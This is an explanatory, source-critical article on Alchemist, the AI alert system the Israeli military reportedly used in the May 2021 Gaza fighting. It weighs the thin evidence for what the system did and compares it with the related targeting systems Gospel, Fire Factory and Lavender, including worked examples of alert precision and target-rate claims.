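# Alchemist: the Israeli military's AI alert system in the May 2021 Gaza fighting

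## The May 2021 fighting and how Alchemist became known

Alchemist is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used during eleven days of fighting with armed groups in the Gaza Strip in May 2021 to warn commanders in the field of likely attacks. Two other systems became public at the same time: Gospel, which recommends targets for air strikes, and Depth of Wisdom, about which very little is public. Most descriptions of Alchemist go back to a single newspaper article, Anna Ahronheim's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*, which the Jerusalem Post published on 27 May 2021, six days after the fighting ended.

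### The fighting

The IDF called its fighting with Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, Operation Guardian of the Walls. The Moshe Dayan Center's *Operation Guardian of the Walls* dates the operation to 10 to 21 May 2021. The armed groups fired more than 4,300 rockets, according to the Middle East Forum's *Understanding Israel's Destruction of Hamas' "Metro"*. Israel responded mainly from the air. It said it struck 1,500 targets, Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* for the American broadcaster NPR. Gaza's health ministry counted at least 243 Palestinians dead.

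On the night of 13 May, Israel carried out one of the heaviest strikes, against the tunnel network that Israelis call the Metro. *IDF Pulverizes Hamas' 'Metro' Underground City* (Savir, 2021) reported the next day that about 160 aircraft hit more than 150 underground targets in northern Gaza while artillery and tanks fired from along the border.

Those ground forces did not enter Gaza. Harel (2021), in *The Army Achieved Its Goal in the Gaza War*, described a limited campaign fought from a distance, and Ahronheim, in the July 2021 article *The AI game changer*, wrote that troops did not manoeuvre inside Gaza. In the early hours of 14 May, however, the IDF spokesperson strongly hinted at a ground offensive in an official announcement. According to Al-Monitor (2021), the hint was part of a ruse to drive Hamas commanders into the tunnels before the bombing.

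Because Israel did not invade Gaza, the soldiers Alchemist could have warned were on the Israeli side of the border, within range of fire from Gaza, rather than fighting in its streets. The system achieved any results it had in 2021 under those conditions.

### Who collects the intelligence and who acts on it

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Aspects of the Activity of Unit 9900 in the Intelligence Directorate*, a Hebrew audit that closed in January 2018, lists three collection units in Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate: Unit 8200 for signals, Unit 504 for human sources, and Unit 9900 for visual intelligence and mapping. Unit 9900 uses satellites, fighter jets, light aircraft and remotely piloted aircraft. Ahronheim credits Unit 8200 with Alchemist, Gospel and Depth of Wisdom, and Siman-Tov's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (2022) describes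 it as leading the IDF's move to AI.

The directorate's research division turns what these units collect into assessments and targets, and the air force strikes the targets. In May 2021 the IDF also ran dozens of "attack cells" between the two, rooms in which intelligence reservists worked beside officers of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Ynetnews' *How data and AI drove the IDF operation in Gaza* follows one cell through a strike on a Hamas commander's house. An officer halted the attack because a drone operator had seen people under a nearby palm tree. A Shin Bet officer telephoned a neighbour to have them moved. When three of them stayed, the cell fired a small missile at the road, and an officer cleared the pilot to bomb only after that.

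While all of this serves attack, Alchemist was meant to serve soldiers on the ground, whom intelligence had long been slow to reach. In *No target is un-hackable. Period*, a September 2021 interview in Israel Hayom, a deputy commander of Unit 8200 identified only as Colonel Y. recalled that the unit once worked only for the strategic level, and that he was already a seasoned major when he first set foot in a field command centre. Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff in 2021, had wanted to change this since his days as a field commander. According to a speaker in Israel Defense's *Five-dimensional combat*, Kochavi wanted every brigade command centre and brigade intelligence officer to receive the wealth of material that had stayed at higher headquarters. The IDF still had far to go at the start of 2018, when qualified people filled only about 38 percent of the posts in the terrain teams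 that Unit 9900 attaches to brigades, according to the Comptroller's audit. Ahronheim describes Alchemist as a warning system on a commander's tablet, which fits this effort to get intelligence to units in the field.

### From raw data to a warning

Ahronheim lists four kinds of intelligence that the IDF gathered on Gaza. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Visual intelligence comes from photographs and video. Human intelligence comes from informants and other people who provide information. Geographical intelligence comes from maps, terrain data and satellite images tied to exact locations.

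Each kind is weak alone, which is the reason for sensor fusion: combining data from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. Colonel Y. gave Israel Hayom an example, a pit for firing rockets. Software searches the imagery for disturbed soil and for a cloth that may hide the digging, although the cloth looks like any clothesline in Gaza. It works out how many days the digging took, adds intelligence from other sources, and produces coordinates. (The system he was describing was Gospel.)

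An example with invented numbers shows why combining the two sources helps. Suppose one suspicious patch of ground in a hundred hides a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 99. If a covering cloth is ten times as common over launchers as over other suspicious patches, seeing one raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. If a certain kind of intercepted call is also twenty times as likely where there is a launcher, intercepting one raises the odds to 200 to 99, or about 67 percent. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two sources go wrong for unrelated reasons. If an analyst judged a vague call suspicious because of the cloth, the call is weaker evidence than assumed here.

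In practice, software derives such ratios from past examples through machine learning, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and it can be no better than those examples. Its output may then go to a person as a warning or a recommendation. Software that leaves the decision to that person is called a decision-support system. According to Siman-Tov, the commander of Unit 8200 believed that machines would not replace people in intelligence decisions for the foreseeable future.

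### The central data platform

Fusion requires data to be in one place, which is usually not the case in intelligence organisations. In *Embracing the Organized Mess*, a study of Israeli military AI, Dolinko and Antebi (2023) point out that secrecy keeps Israeli defence bodies from using one another's data centres, sometimes even within the same organisation. Old data may also need cleaning and rearranging before a model can use them.

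According to Ahronheim, the IDF dealt with this in the years before the operation by building a platform that held all its data on the armed groups in Gaza, which analysts could search for intelligence. Colonel Y. described a similar but larger system, a Military Intelligence Directorate database that takes in material collected online and from the air, sea and land. He said it contains the vast majority of the data in the IDF, and that Unit 8200 is responsible for recording, analysing and distributing the material. The Gaza platform may be part of that database or an earlier name for it. Neither Ahronheim nor Colonel Y. clarifies this or gives the platform's name, size or completion date.

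The demand for such a system came partly from Israeli war plans. The Washington Institute explains that Herzi Halevi, a former head of the IDF's Southern Command, had drawn up a plan for Gaza that called for mass firepower, delivered faster and with more precise intelligence than before. To strike that quickly, the military would need to find new targets just as quickly.

The two accounts seem to conflict over where the technology came from. Ahronheim writes that the IDF relied on technology already on the civilian market and adapted it for military use. Colonel Y. said that he could not go to Google, Facebook or Microsoft and take what he needed, and that the unit had to do the work alone. But he also acknowledged that people in the civilian world know how to exploit masses of data. Most likely, the IDF borrowed general methods and tools and built the intelligence system around them itself.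 Which products it adapted for Alchemist, if any, is not public.

Davidi is less admiring in *Civilian Disruption, Military Intelligence*, a later Hebrew chapter from the IDF's publishing house. He argues that shared platforms, civilian working methods and AI tools raised the directorate's output and pace but weakened its structures of responsibility and control. He also finds that the distinction between collecting intelligence and researching it disappeared, which helps explain how a signals unit came to build software that issues warnings and recommends targets, work that analysts elsewhere would once have done.

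### The article of 27 May 2021

Ahronheim's article relies on an unnamed senior officer in the IDF Intelligence Corps. The officer called AI "a key component and power multiplier in fighting the enemy", and Ahronheim reports that the military was calling the operation the first AI war. The officer's other quoted remarks concern the mapping of the tunnels and a new centre that produced hundreds of targets during the fighting. None of the quotations mentions Alchemist, which Ahronheim describes in her own words without attribution. The officer may well have supplied this information, but a reader cannot tell whether it came from a briefing, a document or several conversations.

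The story spread quickly, but the repetition added no evidence. A blog post signed WNU Editor (2021) reproduced the opening paragraphs. Worthy News' *Israel: Latest battle against Hamas was the first Artificial Intelligence war* repeated the names of the three systems and credited the Post. Ahronheim's July article repeated the passages on the platform and on civilian technology almost word for word but left out the names of the three systems.

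An officer in that position would know whether a system called Alchemist existed and which unit built it, and had little to gain from inventing a name, so the article is reasonably good evidence on those points. It is also good evidence of how the IDF wanted people to see its technology a week after the ceasefire. It is much weaker evidence of how well the technology worked, because the officer belonged to the branch whose work was under discussion, gave no error rates and released no data. The officer was also anonymous, so nobody could hold him or her to the account later.

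There are also specific reasons to treat the article with caution. Less than two weeks earlier, the IDF had used an official announcement to mislead Hamas, which also reads the Israeli press. An army that wants to deter its enemy has a motive to overstate its intelligence capabilities. The article is also imprecise in places. It gives two different counts of the militants killed, and its wording implies that Unit 8200's soldiers developed all three programs during the fighting, whereas Brumfiel found that Gospel had won an innovation award in 2020. If the wording is wrong about Gospel, it is not reliable evidence of when Alchemist was built.

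Still, officials who briefed Ynetnews that month said their largest failure of the campaign was not preventing the rocket barrages. This admission makes it less likely that they invented their claims of success outright, though it isn't evidence about Alchemist in particular.

### The search for a second source

No IDF statement or Hebrew report from those days has surfaced that names Alchemist independently of Ahronheim, but several separate accounts support the wider story. In the Ynetnews report, also from May 2021, a senior intelligence official calls the operation an artificial intelligence war and says that the IDF had adopted machine learning for the first time. Israel National News quotes two officers of the research division, a Major Y. and a Captain E., and describes how Unit 9900 used AI to map tunnels and find rocket launchers. Neither report mentions Alchemist, and both may stem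 from the same round of briefings as the Jerusalem Post article, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it looks. A news story archived on the site News Sniffer is not an independent source either, because it repeats the senior officer's remark about AI as a "power multiplier" and credits it only to "Israeli media". The IDF's intelligence division also briefed Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, on its AI in 2021, according to a Washington Post story that the NZ Herald reprinted.

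Officers who later spoke publicly confirmed the use of AI but not the existence of Alchemist. CTech's *Israeli military's digital transformation on full display in Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that Omer Dagan, head of the IDF's digital and data unit, Lotem, told a conference in June 2021 about a new system that displayed all launches and hits, but he did not name Alchemist. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, a Colonel Yoav, said publicly that AI had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile units in 2021.

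Colonel Y.'s silence about Alchemist is more striking because he was deputy commander of the unit that supposedly built it. He discussed Gospel by name. When the interviewer objected that rockets fired at Jerusalem had taken Israel by surprise, he answered that warning was the unit's most basic mission and did not mention Alchemist, which was built to give warnings. However, the interviewer was asking about a surprise to the whole country, and a tool for alerting a company commander to an anti-tank team would have been an odd reply. Secrecy could also explain the omission.

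Gospel, by contrast, has support outside the article. The IDF attributes it to Unit 8200 in posts on its website, as Brumfiel notes, and described its use again in November 2023. Dolinko and Antebi named Alchemist two years after the operation, but they describe its function differently from Ahronheim. For figures on rocket launchers, they cite a Hebrew report by the journalist Bohbot. Judging by its title, the report covers the technology that the IDF first operated in Gaza, and it is the most promising lead to a second description of Alchemist from the time.

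## What Alchemist did, and whether its alerts worked

Ahronheim's description of what Alchemist did is two sentences long. Two later descriptions by Israeli researchers are no longer than that, and they differ on the system's function. One describes it as detecting targets, and the other as collecting information for a targeting process.

### Warning, detection or collection

According to Ahronheim, Alchemist used machine learning to alert troops in the field to possible attacks by Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Unit commanders had it on a tablet, and it updated as the situation changed. This is the account closest in time to the fighting, and the only one that specifies a user, a device and a purpose. It is unclear how many commanders had the system, because Ahronheim's phrase "every unit commander in the field who had the system" could mean that every commander had a tablet, or only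 that those who had one used it.

Dolinko and Antebi wrote two years later that Alchemist provides "real-time visual detection of targets". They cite Antebi's earlier article on the operation, *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (2022). Antebi directs the technology programme at the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, and is a major in the air force reserve, so the description comes from someone with good access. It also fits the conditions of May 2021, when cameras could in principle capture much of what threatened soldiers along the border. Dolinko and Antebi add that better accuracy helped the IDF halve the enemy's launchers for the Kornet, an advanced anti-tank missile, but they do not credit Alchemist in particular.

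Two details count against their description. Ahronheim attributes a very similar ability to Unit 9900, whose satellites automatically detected changes in the terrain in real time so that the IDF could hit launch positions after they fired. Dolinko and Antebi credit early warning of attacks to a different system, from the IDF's Computer and IT Directorate (also called the C4I Directorate), which runs much of the military's communications and software. The IDF may have had two warning systems from two branches, or someone may have attached the description of one program to the name of another.

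The third account comes from Tal Mimran, a legal scholar who coordinates the International Law Forum at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, he described a three-stage process. Alchemist "collects the information". A system called Fire Factory sorts it into categories, which may reveal possible threats to soldiers or possible targets. Gospel then uses the result to propose military targets. Mimran is not an engineer, but he has sat in the deliberations where experts weigh the intelligence, risks and legality of a proposed strike. The Israeli military declined to comment for the article.

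### Whether all three can be true

Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, also gave an account that would reconcile the differing descriptions, writing that Alchemist "seems to possess both defensive and offensive capabilities". They wrote that it brings data together on one platform, can identify targets, and promptly tells combatants about threats such as suspicious movements.

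It is technically plausible for one system to both warn troops and help plan strikes. Suppose a camera near the border picks up two men carrying a long tube onto a roof, and an intercepted call suggests that they belong to an anti-tank unit. The system combines the two and estimates that an anti-tank team is on that roof now. A patrol on the Israeli side needs this information to stay out of sight, and an officer planning strikes needs it to attack the roof. Visual detection would be one input, collecting data would be the first step, and the warning would be one of two outputs. According to Dolinko and Antebi, the Computer and IT Directorate's system worked in a similar way, drawing on tanks, cameras, aircraft, drones and ships to warn of possible attacks and help plan the IDF's own.

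But the three descriptions are easy to reconcile because each is only a sentence or two long and contains little that could conflict. Mimran and Dahan hedge with "seems", and they may have merged earlier accounts rather than learned something new. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* (2026) repeats that Alchemist integrates data on a unified platform and informs of threats. Its only citation for this is the page on which Dolinko and Antebi mention visual detection, and that page describes neither a unified platform nor warnings to troops. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, has since grouped Alchemist with Gospel, Fire Factory and Lavender, a system that marks suspected militants, as programs that together generate targets in Gaza. Ahronheim had presented Alchemist as protection for soldiers, and no new evidence appeared between that account and Business Standard's description of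 it as part of a bombing process.

The Japan Times reported in July 2023 that Fire Factory uses data on targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones by priority, and propose a schedule, which human operators vet. Such a program must come after Gospel, which proposes targets, but Mimran put it before Gospel in his interview. Mimran and Dahan also describe Fire Factory as calculating ammunition and allocating targets, so the interview seems inconsistent with Mimran's own written account. He may have simplified for a general reader, or Fire Factory may have had a sorting function that other reports left out.

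The IDF disclosed Fire Factory in 2023, according to *JUSTICE*, and none of these accounts places it in the May 2021 operation. Mimran was speaking during the later war in Gaza and may have been describing an arrangement that did not exist in 2021. Alchemist's warning function is the best supported for the May 2021 operation. Visual detection is plausible as one of its inputs, but the evidence that Alchemist fed a targeting process in 2021 is weak.

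### The steps of an alert

A system like Alchemist has to complete five steps to warn a particular commander of a particular danger. The table shows how far the published record covers each step.

| Step | What has to happen | Evidence for Alchemist |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Sensors and intelligence units supply reports | Partly documented: Mimran and Dahan describe a unified data platform, but nobody has listed the sources that fed it |
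| Match | Software works out which reports concern the same thing, place and moment | Inferred |
| Score | A model estimates how likely an attack is | Ahronheim documents machine learning; the method and training data are unknown |
| Choose recipients | Software or a person decides which units to warn | Unit commanders are documented as users; how the system chose among them is unknown |
| Display | The warning reaches a screen in a usable form | The tablet is documented; what appeared on it is unknown |

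Matching reports is hard because their times and locations may not agree exactly. A camera may record men on a roof at 9:10, and an intercepted call may come at 9:14 from somewhere within 300 metres. The software will miss real threats if it requires an exact match, but if it joins reports too readily, it will combine unrelated events into a false threat. It also needs the positions of Israel's own troops, because a missile team threatens only soldiers within its range and line of sight.

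Attacks on any one stretch of border are rare, so scoring has few examples to draw on. Dolinko and Antebi point out that Israeli defence bodies gather most of their data in routine times, but the patterns change in combat, so a model may be prepared for the previous war. Steven Rogers, a senior scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told AFCEA that AI does well where it has enough examples but is "notoriously bad" at recognising its own failures. Images can be ambiguous to people too. Gary Beckett, a retired F-15 pilot, recalled in the same article that he could not easily tell whether a person was shouldering a rocket-propelled grenade or a farming tool.

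Somebody also has to set the level of risk at which the system sends a warning. A warning is worthwhile when the estimated probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss that a heeded alert would prevent, outweighs the disruption the alert causes, such as a halted patrol or a delayed convoy. If commanders would accept a hundred halted patrols to prevent one deadly hit, they should want a warning whenever the probability exceeds 1 percent. Of the alerts sent at exactly that level, 99 in 100 would be false. A well-designed system can therefore produce many false alarms by design, but soldiers may then stop paying attention to it. The IDF has not made public what level it set for Alchemist or whether an officer had to approve each alert.

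### The tablet and Torch 750

In the same operation, field commanders were already carrying a device that fits much of Ahronheim's description. JNS's *IDF officer post-conflict* reported in June 2021 that the IDF had just made its first wide use of Torch 750, a combat management system from the Israeli arms company Elbit. It ran on tablets or smartphones with a digital radio link and showed the positions of friendly and hostile forces. Every infantry platoon commander could get it, while the older version had gone no lower than company level. Major Amos Shor, who headed the project, said that algorithms sent enemy positions to the commander automatically ("No one needs to click anything") and that Torch could now communicate with the networks of the navy, air force and intelligence units.

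Alchemist may therefore have been a layer on Torch, with Unit 8200's software producing the warnings and Elbit's device displaying them. This arrangement would save commanders from needing a second screen and would explain how a signals intelligence unit got its product to so many users. Torch already held the positions of friendly troops, which an alert system needs to choose whom to warn.

Still, Shor did not name Alchemist, and Ahronheim did not name Torch. The IDF could have had reason to keep signals intelligence on separate equipment, because it is closely guarded. Duplicate devices were still a problem in the IDF years later. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, a 2026 report on military software, Colonel Rotem Bashi described a programme meant to keep soldiers from ending up with overlapping platforms. Bashi commands Matzpen, the software unit of the C4I Directorate.

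Warning of a possible attack means predicting what the enemy might do, which is different from showing where the enemy is, as Torch did. If Alchemist only passed on known enemy positions, it added less to Torch than Ahronheim's description suggests.

### The death of Omer Tabib

The only publicly known case that might show Alchemist's alerts at work ended in a soldier's death. On the morning of 12 May 2021, an anti-tank guided missile from northern Gaza hit a military jeep near Netiv Ha'asara, a community close to the border. It killed Omer Tabib, 21, of the Nahal Brigade, the only soldier killed in the operation. According to the army's statement, reported in AFP's *Israeli soldier killed by Hamas missile from Gaza* (2021), another soldier was seriously wounded and an officer moderately.

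Ahronheim turns to this attack right after describing Alchemist, writing that troops "had been alerted to the possibility of anti-tank fire" aimed at their jeeps outside Netiv Ha'asara. The order suggests that Alchemist gave the warning, but she does not say who or what alerted them. The warning could have come from an ordinary briefing or a radio message.

According to a preliminary investigation reported by Ynetnews (2021) on the day of the attack, a Hamas team spotted the jeep as it drove along the southern side of the hill on which Netiv Ha'asara stands, a stretch exposed to Gaza. Ahronheim wrote two weeks later that the military was still investigating. No final result has come to light, so it remains unknown how specific the warning was, when it arrived and whether the jeep's crew received it.

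If both reports are right, the army foresaw the weapon and the area, yet a jeep still drove where a missile team could see it. The warning may have been too general to act on, because anti-tank fire was possible near the border every day of the operation. Or it may have been precise, and a commander failed to pass it on or judged that the jeep had to make the journey anyway. Only a vague or late warning would count against the alert system, because a precise one would have been a correct prediction even though it did not save Tabib.

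Eight days later an anti-tank missile struck an army bus near the Zikim base, moments after ten paratroopers had got off. Beit Emet's *Miracle in the IDF, anti-tank missile hits bus moments after soldiers exit* (2021) quotes the driver as telling Israel's Channel 12 that there had been no siren. His account doesn't show that Alchemist missed the attack, because a siren is a public alarm and a bus driver is unlikely to have carried a unit commander's tablet. Nobody has reported whether the troops had a warning, and the origin of the warning in the earlier anti-tank hit is unknown.

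### How little one case can show

Even if Alchemist did warn Tabib's unit, we could learn very little from that one case about how well the system works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers spend 1,000 watch periods on the border and attacks come in 5 of them. If the system alerts before 80 percent of attacks (its recall), it gives 4 correct alerts. If it also raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the 995 quiet periods, it gives about 20 false alerts. The share of its alerts that are correct (its precision) is then 4 out of about 24, or about 17 percent.

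This system predicts most attacks and raises a false alarm in only one quiet period out of fifty, but because attacks are rare, a commander would still see five false alarms for every correct warning. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent of quiet periods would reduce the false alarms from about 20 to about 2 and raise the precision to about 67 percent, even if the system predicted no additional attacks.

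The chance that a given attack comes with a warning is 80 percent for a good system like this one, 40 percent for a poor system with half the recall, and 100 percent for a useless system that sends an alert in every period. One attack with a warning is therefore only two-to-one evidence for the good system over the poor one, and it fits the useless system best. Telling the three apart requires knowing how many alerts were not followed by an attack and how many attacks came without an alert. The IDF has published neither figure for Alchemist.

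### Later systems for warning troops

An officer of the Military Intelligence Directorate later described such alerts as a goal. The Jerusalem Post interviewed him at the first Ramon GeoInt360, a geographical intelligence conference. The newspaper's article numbering suggests a date in the second half of 2022, but this is unconfirmed. The officer said he wanted intelligence to flow to a military version of Google Maps and alert troops to a sniper 300 metres away, or an anti-tank team waiting in ambush at 500 metres, so that they could take another route. He called the idea "Waze of War", after the navigation app.

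If that date is right, the remark came more than a year after Ahronheim had described something similar as already in use. The remark makes it less likely that Alchemist gave precise, dependable alerts to every field commander in 2021, but it does not rule out a cruder or less widespread system. The conference was partly meant to show technology companies what the military still needed, so officers had a reason to stress what was missing.

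By then the IDF seems to have had another warning system in service. *New Israeli System Digitally Maps Battlefield, Changing How Wars Are Fought*, O'Connor's report for Newsweek, describes a platform called Identify & Alert, which works out in advance where troops would be exposed to anti-tank fire. When soldiers enter such an area, the system alerts them and their situation room within seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Idan Hariri said it had proved it "saves lives" during two days of fighting with Palestinian militants in August, apparently in 2022. The published summary of the report gives no count of alerts or attacks. The system was in place near Lebanon and on its way to the Syrian border, and *Israel Is Digitally Mapping The War Zone To Identify & Predict Threats*, in The EurAsian Times, also names Gaza.

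Identify & Alert's task is easier than the one Ahronheim attributes to Alchemist. Software can find exposed ground using a terrain map and the positions of friendly troops, without data on whether a missile team is present at that moment. A system of this type could have flagged the slope near Netiv Ha'asara, which was dangerous because it had a line of sight to Gaza.

The alert that Bashi described to Ynetnews in 2026 came still later, apparently when the missile was already in the air. Bashi said that an anti-tank warning reached a soldier at the front within two seconds and saved several troops, and credited sensors that could detect the launch. At an assumed 300 metres per second, a missile fired from 3 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive, so a two-second delay would leave eight seconds to take cover. Detecting a launch doesn't require predicting anyone's intentions, so false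 alarms should be much rarer, but it leaves no time to plan a safer route.

Other reports describe similarly late warnings. Ynetnews reported that software from the C4I Directorate alerted soldiers in Gaza to rockets fired at them. Another Ynetnews report describes a system called Rom that warns ground forces of hostile drones. The 2026 article on Matzpen names about a dozen systems, including one from the Intelligence Directorate, but not Alchemist. No published source links any of these programs to Alchemist. The IDF may have renamed Alchemist, absorbed it into a larger system or dropped it.

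An official told Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, that the newer AI-driven alerts had warned specific units in at least two cases, preventing damage and possibly saving lives. As in the Tabib case, the newspaper's account does not include the number of false alarms or missed attacks.

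## Gospel and Depth of Wisdom, the two systems named with Alchemist

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is the only one of the three systems about which much is public. Israeli officers have discussed it by name, and former insiders have criticised it. Their accounts show at what points people made the decisions when the IDF used Unit 8200's software, and allow the military's figures to be checked against one another.

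### From data to an air strike

In Ahronheim's account, Gospel made recommendations to the research division of Military Intelligence, where analysts used them to prepare targets, which the air force then struck. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, adds detail on most of these steps.

The data came from drones, F-35 fighters, underground seismic monitors and intercepted communications. The IDF combined this data with phone numbers, social media profiles, chat groups and internal documents. Hundreds of algorithms searched the material, some with narrow tasks, such as checking thousands of satellite photographs for the cloth that Hamas used to hide rocket pits. Gospel collected the algorithms' estimates so that analysts could query them. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

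The output was a set of coordinates. In his Israel Hayom interview, also published by JNS as *There is no target that cannot be cracked. Period*, Colonel Y. described the coordinates as recommendations and said that people still had to research and analyse the targets.

People made decisions at three later points. An analyst first decided whether a recommendation was sound, which under Unit 8200's rules required at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the target before it entered the target bank, a stored list of targets. Finally, a commander decided whether and when to strike. In May 2021 the attack cells added their own checks, such as the one that halted a bombing because people were sitting under a palm tree. The Washington Post's sources described the rules for the target bank as general practice, so their accounts don't show how carefully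 anyone checked a particular target in May 2021.

People also chose the examples used to train the software. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded the material they examined and rejected. Software trained this way is given many examples of pits that hid launchers and few of pits that turned out to be drains. It therefore has little basis for telling the two apart, and analysts have to catch more of its errors.

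Colonel Y. said that the IDF first tested Gospel in the May 2021 operation. The system had won an innovation award in 2020, presumably before anyone had used it in combat.

### The targeting directorate

In earlier conflicts the Israeli air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks, Noah Sylvia explains in *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. When Kochavi became chief of staff, he ordered the creation of a General Staff Targeting Directorate to bring together all the units that find targets and to raise their output, Israel National News reported when the directorate was inaugurated.

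The directorate dates from March 2019, according to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'*, a report on Kochavi's 2022 speech. He said that it connected the IDF's existing sensors to AI and needed almost no new ones. It had hundreds of officers and soldiers. The senior officer whom Ahronheim quoted was probably describing all or part of this directorate when he spoke of a new multidisciplinary centre that let the military fight "as long as it needs to".

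### The claim of 200 targets

Dolinko and Antebi report that the IDF produced 200 "high-quality targets" in twelve days, a number that had previously taken almost a year, and that the air force attacked half of them. The rate rose roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.5 targets a day to about 17.

Colonel Yoav, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, also gave the number in a talk at Tel Aviv University. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes him as saying that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets". He did not say how many of them came from Gospel or would have been found by analysts without the software.

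Sources disagree about which war the figure of 200 targets belongs to. Israel Defense and the Jerusalem Post place it in May 2021. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), an article by Mimran and three other legal scholars for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, places it in the war that began in October 2023. The article is almost certainly wrong, because Dolinko and Antebi included the figure in a study whose web sources they last checked on 30 May 2023, four months before that war.

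Kochavi gave much higher numbers after he retired. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* (2023), he said the directorate's "machine" had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 operation, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before then. The table compares these claims with two others from serving officers.

| Source of the claim | New rate | Earlier rate | Increase |
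|---|---|---|---|
| Dolinko and Antebi | 200 in twelve days, about 17 a day | 200 in almost a year, about 0.5 a day | About 30 times |
| Colonel Y., 2021 | "Hundreds" in four days, at least 50 a day | Not given | Unknown |
| Kochavi, 2022 | A year's targets in one or two months | Not given | 6 to 12 times |
| Kochavi, 2023 | 100 a day | 50 a year, about 0.14 a day | About 730 times |

Some of the differences may arise because the speakers had different periods in mind. Kochavi's 2022 figure describes the directorate's work in general and varied by region. His figure of 100 a day applied "once this machine was activated", which suggests the IDF switched the system on for only part of the operation. If all 200 targets came from the four days Colonel Y. mentioned, the rate was 50 a day. It reaches 100 a day only if they came from two days. The earlier rates are harder to reconcile, because 50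 a year and 200 in almost a year can't both describe the same kind of target in the same place and period.

According to The Washington Post, a Unit 8200 commander said in a talk at Tel Aviv University that the IDF had used data science to hit 450 targets in the 2021 fighting, which the newspaper misdates to June. Its examples match those in Yoav's talk, so this is probably the same event. The 450 targets can't all have come from the 200, but the larger figure might include older targets that software helped to locate again or update.

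These accounts also use "half" in two ways. Dolinko and Antebi mean the half of the new targets that the air force attacked. Israel National News reported in 2021 that the IDF destroyed hundreds of targets, such as missile launchers, in the first days, and that AI had identified half of them. Neither figure measures the share of targets that the software identified correctly.

The difference between 17 and 100 new targets a day matters because the directorate was meant to keep the IDF from running out of targets. Israel said it struck 1,500 targets in eleven days, or about 136 a day. If the bank held 2,000 targets at the start and each strike used up one, it would have lasted about 15 days with no additions, 17 days with 17 additions a day, and 55 days with 100. On Dolinko and Antebi's figures, the new targets would have extended the bombing by only about two days. Half of 200 is only about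 7 percent of the 1,500 targets struck, so most strikes must have hit targets that the IDF already had or that didn't count as high-quality.

### What a "quality target" could be

Ahronheim reports that the IDF had gathered thousands of targets in Gaza over the two years before the operation, and hundreds more in real time. Even 2,000 targets in two years would be nearly 3 a day, about five times the earlier rate that Dolinko and Antebi imply.

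Both reports can be true if "quality" targets were a small class. At 200 a year they would have been at most a fifth of those thousands, and at Kochavi's 50 a year at most a twentieth. Nobody who used the figure defined "quality". It may refer to a target's importance, so that a senior commander's house counts and one of many launch pits doesn't, or to how much the IDF knew about the target. In his 2022 speech Kochavi described a strike in the north for which intelligence had identified which floor of a seven-storey building held ammunition.

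"Almost a year" may instead describe the time before 2019. The directorate would then have gathered its thousands of targets at a much faster peacetime rate, and part of the thirtyfold increase would have come from reorganisation and hundreds of staff rather than AI. War also makes some targets easier to find, since a hidden launcher reveals its position when it fires. Isolating what Gospel added would require comparing the output of similar teams with and without it under the same conditions, and the IDF has published no such comparison.

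Evidence from 2023 suggests that the rate of 100 targets a day lasted only briefly, if at all. The directorate entered the war that October with several thousand targets in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. At 100 a day, it would have added about 87,000 in the 869 days between the end of the 2021 operation and the start of the war. Some targets expire because people move and militants abandon sites, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Kochavi's 2022 claim of a 6- to 12-fold increase fits a bank of several thousand targets much better.

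### Colonel Yoav's tool for finding people

Yoav also described a system that is easy to confuse with Gospel. An operator gives it a list of people whom intelligence has already incriminated, and it searches for other dangerous people, presumably by looking for what they share with those on the list. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. Israel Defense writes that this system "joins" Alchemist and Gospel, so it was a separate program.

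The Jerusalem Post reported that data science and AI helped the IDF target at least one commander of a Hamas missile squad and one of the group's anti-tank units. But resembling a militant is weak evidence of being one, because a militant's brother or driver may call the same numbers and visit the same houses.

Identifying the members of an armed group is also different from finding where a known member is hiding. In the interview that JNS republished from Israel Hayom, Colonel Y. acknowledged that Unit 8200 had made no breakthrough in the effort to locate and kill Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military commander, and Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza.

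Israel Defense reports that the unit updated "the system" about 150 times during the operation, a dozen times a day, though that term may refer to Unit 8200's AI tools as a whole. The engineers may have been adding new intelligence or fixing faults. Either way, tests from before the operation would have revealed little about the version in use on the last day.

Yoav's description closely resembles later reports about Lavender. Of the two better-known programs, Gospel identifies fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender identifies people (Sylvia, 2025). The Washington Post dates Lavender to 2020 and reports that it scored how likely a person was to be a militant, using signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers. Yoav may have been describing Lavender or a forerunner, but no published account connects his description to either.

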